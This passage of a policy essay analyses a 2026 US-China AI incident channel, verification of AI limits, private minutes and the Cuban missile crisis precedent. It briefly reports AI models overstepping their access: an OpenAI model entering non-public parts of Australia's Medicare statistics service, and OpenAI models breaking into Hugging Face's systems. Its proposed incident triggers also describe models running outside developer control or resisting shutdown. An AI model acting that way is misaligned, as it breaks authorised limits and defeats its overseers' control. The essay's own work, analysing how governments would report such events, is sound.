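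Beijing would be suspicious of devices inside the chips. American rules of January 2026 require chips for China to pass through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University, this increased Chinese worries about tampering and hidden back doors. A chip that also reported on its owner to a foreign inspector would worry Beijing more. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe unsolved problems of that approach and suggest that devices vetted by both sides could help.

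#### Finding what a country hides

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that as facilities get smaller, finding hidden computing is the first kind of check to stop working. Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. It had located the buildings for only about 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, already have no known owner. Half a million chips would fill 50 sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

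New chips are easier to track because few firms can make them. Three companies produce the fast memory that advanced chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But Chinese-made chips already made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, by Fudan's figures. Tracking China's supply would therefore require access to Chinese factories as well as cooperation from foreign ones.

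Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on it, from whistleblower rewards to automated review of a company's code. Scher cites a study of the technical improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Satellites can reliably find only clusters at least 1,250 times that size, and Scher considers research on this scale effectively undetectable. Verification is less hopeless than this suggests, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs more chips, and because the people able to push the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. However, AI systems may soon do much of that research, and software is easier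 to copy and hide than people.

Governments have seldom used the intrusive rights they already have. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

A limit on releasing models is easier to observe than a limit on training them, because models are released for people to use. Outsiders may see no sign of a model that a laboratory or ministry uses only internally. Harm from a release also comes faster, and if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

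### The incident channel

An incident channel depends on shared definitions as heavily as a limit on training does, even though it looks more modest. If one government decides not to report an event, the other can learn of it only from spies or the press.

No official has said publicly who would staff the channel between the United States and China or what either side should do after a warning. The closest thing to an American definition is a proposal from the talks before the September summit that Stan describes as an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, and that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

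One recent event shows how widely reasonable definitions can differ. OpenAI reported that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. US officials could fairly say that this threatened nobody's national security, but a Chinese official who thought the channel was for loss of control over AI would have expected a call.

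#### Twelve events and two lists

Suppose that 12 things go wrong in one country's laboratories in a year. The home government's definition of an incident covers 6 of them, the other government's covers 8, and 4 meet both definitions.

| Events | Number | Does the home side warn? | Does the other side expect a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| On the other side's list only | 4 | No | Yes |
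| On the home side's list only | 2 | Yes | No |
| On neither list | 2 | No | No |

The home government fully keeps its promise as it understands it and sends 6 warnings. The other government expected 8, but it receives only 4 of those, plus 2 it did not expect. When it finds out about the missing 4, it may conclude that its rival hides half of its accidents.

A government might remember that the lists differ and make allowances, but an unreported event then becomes weaker evidence of dishonesty. Suppose it starts out 80 percent confident that the home side is honest, and believes that a dishonest government would hide three-quarters of the events on its list. An honest government using its own list would still leave out half of them, so learning of one unreported event should lower its confidence only to about 73 percent. With a single shared list, an honest government might still miss 1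 event in 10 through slow reporting, and the same discovery would cut confidence to about 35 percent. Making allowances for two lists therefore protects an honest government from false suspicion but makes a dishonest one harder to detect.

#### A short list of triggers

The two governments can fix this by agreeing on a short list of events that always require a warning. Such a list might read:

- A model is running on computers that its developer does not control, and the developer did not put it there.
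- A model has entered a computer system belonging to someone else without permission.
- Someone has stolen the weights of an unreleased model.
- A developer has tried for an hour to shut a model down and failed.

Suppose the agreed list covers 7 of the 12 events: the 4 on both lists, 2 that only the other side wanted, and 1 that only the home side had. The other side now expects 7 warnings and receives 7. It gives up warnings about 2 events it cared about, and the home side has to report 2 that it would have kept quiet.

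Washington can publish this list as "SI incidents" and Beijing can publish it as 人工智能事件 ("AI incidents"). None of the four lines depends on the definition of "artificial intelligence" or "super intelligence", because each describes something that happened. The OpenAI model's visit to the Medicare service would fall under the second line whatever either government called the technology.

The governments could also keep a category for voluntary messages on any other subject. Either side could send one at any time, and neither could complain if none arrived.

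A list does not help if the government never hears of the event. Most of these events would happen inside companies, and according to the Arms Control Association's article on anticipatory arms control, the most consequential AI capabilities often come out of private laboratories before regulators understand them. Each government would need a domestic rule requiring its developers to report the same triggers within hours. This is the most demanding part of the promise, and neither government has to describe it to the other's public.

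Canfil (2026) gives a reason to hesitate, arguing in *Convergent Flexibility* that efforts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. A list written in 2026 might well miss the worst accident of 2028, and a lawyer could then say that no warning was due. The voluntary category would help a little, and reviewing the list at every meeting would help more, if the meetings take place.

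### Safeguards for two public accounts

Four safeguards would let each government keep its own public account without putting the commitment at risk.

- A private agreed minute. Officials write one text of what each side will do, in both languages, and both initial it. For the incident channel it would hold the triggers, the deadline for a warning and the names of the offices at each end. It would not need to name the technology in the same way in both versions.
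- Advance sight of each other's text. Each government shows the other its readout a day before publishing. The other cannot veto the wording, but it can point out a conflict. In September 2026 a single call could have settled whether the next exchange was due "by" or "in" November.
- A standing technical body. Engineers and officials meet on fixed dates, go through doubtful cases in private and update the definitions, as the Standing Consultative Commission did for missiles.
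- A rule against contradicting the operative commitment. Each government may rename the commitment, explain it to suit its public or leave it out of a readout. Neither may deny it, publish a version that requires different conduct, or announce that the other has agreed to something outside the minute.

The last rule would restrain both sides. Beijing could not turn an agreed duty into a "guiding target," and the White House could not announce that Xi had accepted a new name for AI unless he had.

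A technical body would need some protection from disputes on other issues. Now that the AI talks run through the trade channel, a quarrel over tariffs could easily lead either side to cancel the next session, much as Beijing dropped nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments could agree in the minute to keep the incident channel open even when other talks stop. This would not force either side to respond, but a government that had signed the minute would find it harder to explain not responding.

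### The objection to private minutes

Skeptics have good reasons to distrust a private minute. It may leak, and then each public learns that its government did not tell it everything. It may also be worthless in a crisis, because a new president can say he never agreed to it and a foreign ministry can dismiss it as a historical document.

Negotiators can limit the harm from leaks by putting nothing in the minute that would be damaging if a newspaper printed it. A list of triggers and telephone numbers contains no concession on Taiwan or chips. Any sentence that negotiators want to hide from their own legislature should go in a public agreement or be left out. An American minute would not stay fully private in any case, since a congressional committee can ask for many non-binding texts. Much of this minute could be public. The governments would need to withhold only the contact details and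 the finer thresholds, which attackers could exploit.

The drawback of that answer is that a minute that would embarrass nobody gains no credibility from being private, so the two sides have to make it credible by using it. They could send a test message every month and work through an invented accident twice a year, so that each would notice within weeks if the other had stopped taking part. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

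No minute can stop a government from disowning it, but the temptation to do so varies greatly by commitment. A government that abandons the incident channel saves little and stops receiving warnings as well as sending them. Secretly breaking a limit on training, however, could let a government gain months on its rival before anyone noticed. A training limit would therefore need matching public numbers and on-site inspectors, and a confidential minute would be a poor substitute for either.

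## What do differing accounts cost people outside the negotiation?

An initialed private minute might help two governments keep an AI commitment, but people outside the negotiation have to act on what they can read. Allies plan around an agreement, legislators are supposed to check it, companies carry it out and the public judges it. The best record of what they can lose comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Washington and Moscow hid part of the bargain that ended it.

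### The missiles in Turkey

The crisis began when American planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On October 27 Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in return for withdrawing the Soviet missiles. Kennedy's public reply did not mention Turkey. He wrote that the United States would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the Soviets withdrew their weapons from the island under UN supervision. Khrushchev accepted over Radio Moscow the next morning.

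On the evening of the 27th, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months but that Washington could not say so publicly. The president and eight advisers had settled on this message. They did not tell Vice President Lyndon Johnson, the director of the CIA or the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two days later Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev that recorded the understanding. Robert Kennedy gave it back and, by Dobrynin's account, explained that such a letter might surface one day and ruin his political career. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

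The secret came out slowly.

| Year | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|
| 1969 | Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*, described the talk about Turkey but denied a bargain |
| 1982 | Six of the advisers acknowledged the private assurance in *Time* magazine |
| 1989 | Theodore Sorensen, who had edited the memoir, admitted removing an explicit reference to the deal |
| Mid-1990s | Historians published Dobrynin's cable |

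The settlement had a second weak point, which anyone who read the public letters could see from the start. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so Washington could argue that its no-invasion pledge had never fully taken effect, while Moscow treated the pledge as binding. The problem did little harm, and in 1970 Nixon's government privately confirmed the understanding when the Soviets asked.

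The secret term did more damage. Turkey's government had publicly refused to be part of a trade, and American officials assured the NATO allies that there had been none. İsmet İnönü, then Turkey's prime minister, said in 1970 that the Americans had told him the missiles were obsolete and that he had learned of the bargain only later. Castro, Moscow's ally, recalled that he also found out late, in 1963, when Khrushchev was reading him correspondence with Washington and came to a passage about Turkey.

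Two officials who had been in the room when Kennedy approved the message to Dobrynin misled Congress too. In January 1963 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk in a closed hearing whether the removal of the Jupiters had any connection with Cuba, and Rusk assured him that it had none. The next month Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a House subcommittee that there had been "absolutely no deal."

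The false account also hurt people who had been right, such as Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, who had suggested trading away the bases in Turkey. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* quoted an unnamed official as saying that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich."

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that the secrecy had "misled our colleagues, our countrymen, our successors, and our allies" into thinking firmness had been enough. Leslie Gelb, a former State Department official, went further in *Foreign Policy* in 2012 and blamed the myth for half a century of American distrust of compromise. That is hard to establish, because Johnson, whose war in Vietnam is the usual example, had himself supported a trade during the crisis and hardly needed to be told that one was possible. Still, the officials who later studied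 the crisis lacked a key fact, that Kennedy had agreed to a trade.

A defender of the secrecy can argue that the deal may have prevented a nuclear war, and that Kennedy might not have made the concession if he had needed to defend it before NATO and the voters. Most people would accept twenty years of inaccurate history to avoid a nuclear war. But this argument justifies the secrecy on the night of October 27 much better than it justifies the testimony of 1963, which was given after the missiles had left Cuba.

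In 1962 the American and Soviet public accounts matched on Turkey because neither mentioned a deal, so a careful reader comparing them would have found nothing to question. The American and Chinese accounts of AI in 2026 differ visibly, which helps outsiders see where to look. Secret terms are more dangerous than visible differences, and comparing readouts cannot rule them out.

### Allies

Washington has been asking its partners to side with it on AI while opening its own talks with Beijing. *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (China Economic Review, August 2026) summarized a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries. The draft warned that they would be excluded from the American-led AI coalition if they also joined China's. Kazakhstan, a possible source of critical minerals, had already joined both. About five weeks later, the White House announced the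 Dialogue with China.

Beijing has used this. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to Yicai, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles (封闭排他的小圈子). China's own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had started in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

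China's partners have worries of their own. In September, Pakistan, a founding member of that organization, warned the UN Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology," according to Roytburg's (2026) Fortune report, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A government that has heard this warning might be uneasy reading Bessent's remarks about keeping advanced models away from non-state actors.

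For an American ally, the most important difference between the two texts is how they describe the Dialogue's place in the US-China relationship. If it is a narrow safety line, as the White House fact sheet suggests, Tokyo or The Hague loses nothing by it. If it is part of a broad bargain over "strategic stability," as Beijing describes it, allies' interests could be under discussion too. The Netherlands has the clearest stake. A bill before Congress would put foreign makers of chip equipment under American controls if their own governments did not impose matching ones, and the Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If an American president privately promised Beijing leniency on chips while ASML was losing sales to American pressure, the Dutch would be in İnönü's position. There is no public sign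 of such a promise.

Analysts in allied countries can do some of the checking themselves. *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of comments on the September visit for the Central European institute CEIAS. In it, Björn Jerdén, director of the Swedish National China Centre, concluded that Xi had obtained the AI dialogue and the incident channel, but no announced easing of export controls and no publicly confirmed concession on Taiwan. Jerdén had to rely on what was announced. Reagan at least sent Taipei private assurances alongside his 1982 communiqué, and allies who want something similar on AI would have to ask for it.

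Europeans have complained less about the wording of the readouts than about their own absence from the talks, which identical readouts would not have changed. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist García Herrero (2026) predicted "a G2 managing its own incidents bilaterally" while Brussels regulated products it did not make. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had endorsed a slower pace of AI development on September 16, and eight EU members had backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models.

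But allies can't tell from either text whether Washington would warn Beijing before it warned Tokyo if, for example, an American company's model got loose on servers in Japan. Washington could settle this by promising to give its allies the same warning at the same time as Beijing, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

### Legislatures

American lawmakers began asking for an AI agreement with China before the September summit. On September 18, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) publicized one appeal. Five days later, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement on testing, monitoring and human control, with "technological verification" of its terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's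 *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that all 17 were Democrats and that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems. The texts from the September summit contain no testing standard, verification or pause.

Other Democrats feared that Trump would concede too much. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused him of negotiating away export controls, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set export policy by law and not leave it to talks with Beijing. A White House spokesman answered that the administration had the most rigorous controls in modern history. The published results include no new concession on chips, but a private one would not appear in them, so they don't fully support either side. Congress can read changes to export rules when the Commerce Department publishes them, but the department keeps individual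 licenses confidential, so a promise to approve licenses would be the easiest concession to hide.

The differences between the two readouts give a committee specific questions, which are harder for a witness to evade than a general question about safety. A senator could ask Bessent whether Xi agreed to the term "super intelligence," whether the channel stays open if Beijing suspends the Dialogue over Taiwan, and which events oblige an American official to use the channel. The senator could also ask him where the two leaders recorded the promise about military AI that he described on television.

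A committee can also demand the underlying texts, within the limits of the reporting law. The AI channel's terms could fall outside that law if they ended up in a military instrument. Below its eight points, the list published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and the terms could be placed there.

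Asking questions isn't enough, since Rusk gave a false answer even under direct questioning in a closed room, but Congress has stronger tools. It could refuse to fund the channel's staff until it has seen the operating rules. It could also write its own definition of an incident into law and require developers to report to a federal office. That definition would be public, whatever the two presidents called an incident. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, does not question ministers in public about informal understandings.

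### Companies

No company is a party to the September understanding, and neither government's text requires developers to do anything. Companies are bound by their own country's laws, licenses and contracts. An American laboratory has no obligation under the phrase "communication channel for SI incidents" until its government writes it into one of those.

An AI laboratory still has to decide what to do when something goes wrong. Last summer OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After a similar event, a laboratory's lawyer might ask which official description covered it. Bessent mentioned "serious" incidents in his November speech. He had earlier proposed a notification system for incidents related to national security, and in September he said future talks might address autonomous agents that nobody can control, as The Express Tribune's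 *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported. The break-in might count as a serious incident and as one involving uncontrollable agents, but not as one related to national security.

Domestic law doesn't guarantee that a government will learn of an accident in time to warn others. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law counts a loss of control if somebody dies or is injured, so a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. Beijing may therefore hear of an accident at a Chinese company long before Washington hears of one at an American company,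 which would delay any warning from Washington.

A careful company would report to its own government under the widest plausible reading of "incident", leave officials to decide whether to tell Beijing, and ask for written instructions. This would cause the company some embarrassment but protect it from the accusation that it hid something. However, a competitor that reads "incident" narrowly will report fewer of them and look safer.

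President Trump's remarks pointed the other way. On the morning of the September talks, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He also wrote that this was China's position. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and spoke about keeping AI under human control. Roytburg saw a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy, since Treasury Secretary Bessent had just proposed a formal channel. In Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes. An executive would expect no new duties after listening to Trump, but would start writing a reporting procedure after listening to Bessent.

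Some companies want the duties. The day before the talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for a sequence of small agreements, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to verify each other's promises, then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting. García Herrero thinks commercial interest explains part of this, because a slowdown that also bound China would preserve the American lead. She reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as fearmongering. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also resisted his call.

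The way a policy is described can cost a company money even when the company's duties stay the same. In September a trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google urged Congress to drop a bill that would require location tracking on advanced chips. It argued that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology did harm, since foreign customers might stop trusting that technology. The same worry applies to the incident channel. If Beijing told other countries that the channel was a way for the two governments to supervise AI companies, a customer in Brazil could believe it, and an American firm could do little except point to a White House fact sheet.

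### The public

Readers in each country got an account in which the other side had moved toward their own government's position. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Afterwards, in the state-run Global Times report *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, Wang (2026) quoted an expert who said the outcomes would bring certainty to the relationship. Americans meanwhile read that Xi had adopted Trump's word for the technology.

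The correction reached people outside the negotiation unevenly. About fifty minutes after Xinhua carried the foreign ministry's polite denial, Berkowitz reported for Axios that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed on the term. He was summarizing the American fact sheet and did not mention the denial, so a reader would have needed to check a Chinese source to learn that anyone disagreed. Anyone with a browser can now do that, unlike in 1962, but few people do.

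The press also supplied its own names. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) used the phrase "AI safety channel," which appears in neither government's list, and Berkowitz noted that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone." That link was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a telephone. Washington and Moscow set it up in June 1963, eight months after the missile crisis, through one signed memorandum with an annex on the equipment. People who picture two presidents talking may expect far more from the AI channel than its one-sentence description supports.

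The Associated Press, in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), called the Chinese statement light on details. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research group, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized." He may be right, but the public cannot yet tell whether the contacts have been institutionalized or only announced. The two governments could change that at no risk by publishing the date of each test message and the number of warnings sent in a year, without their content.

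### When does ambiguity turn destructive?

Scholars of peace agreements have argued for decades about whether vague wording helps the people who must live under it. In *Use of Ambiguities in Peace Agreements* (2001), Dražen Pehar warns that each party can adopt the reading that suits it and see the other's conduct as a violation, so the conflict the agreement was meant to end continues as a dispute over its wording.

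In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008), the Israeli geographer Itay Fischhendler examined the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. The two countries promised to "cooperate in finding sources" for an additional 50 million cubic meters of drinking water a year for Jordan, but the treaty did not settle who would pay for it or how to share a shortage. This vagueness helped both governments present the treaty at home. During the 1999 drought, Israeli officials proposed cutting Jordan's deliveries by more than half. Israel eventually supplied the water, but for a time the vague wording left families in Amman, who already lived with rationing, at risk of a worse shortage.

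The word "incident" in the September texts is more like the missing drought rule than like "one China." Both governments can do without a shared meaning in a quiet year, but they will need one in a crisis.

Defenders of ambiguity make a good point that the alternative is often no agreement. Michael Byers, a Canadian scholar of international law, defended the deliberate vagueness of the Security Council's November 2002 resolution on Iraq. He argued in 2004 that the dispute over the later invasion did less lasting damage to the law because both supporters and opponents could draw on the resolution's text. Limiting the damage to the law did not help Iraqis, however.

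Jonathan Powell, Tony Blair's chief of staff during the Northern Ireland talks, is the most persuasive of the defenders because he thought the method should be used only for a limited time. The 1998 Belfast Agreement obliged the parties only to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. In Powell's view, this ambiguity was essential at the start but later began to undermine the agreement and discredit the government, which then had to insist on action. The Irish Republican Army finished disarming in September 2005, more than five years late. By then the regional government had collapsed, and voters had turned away from the two moderate parties that had done the most to make the deal.
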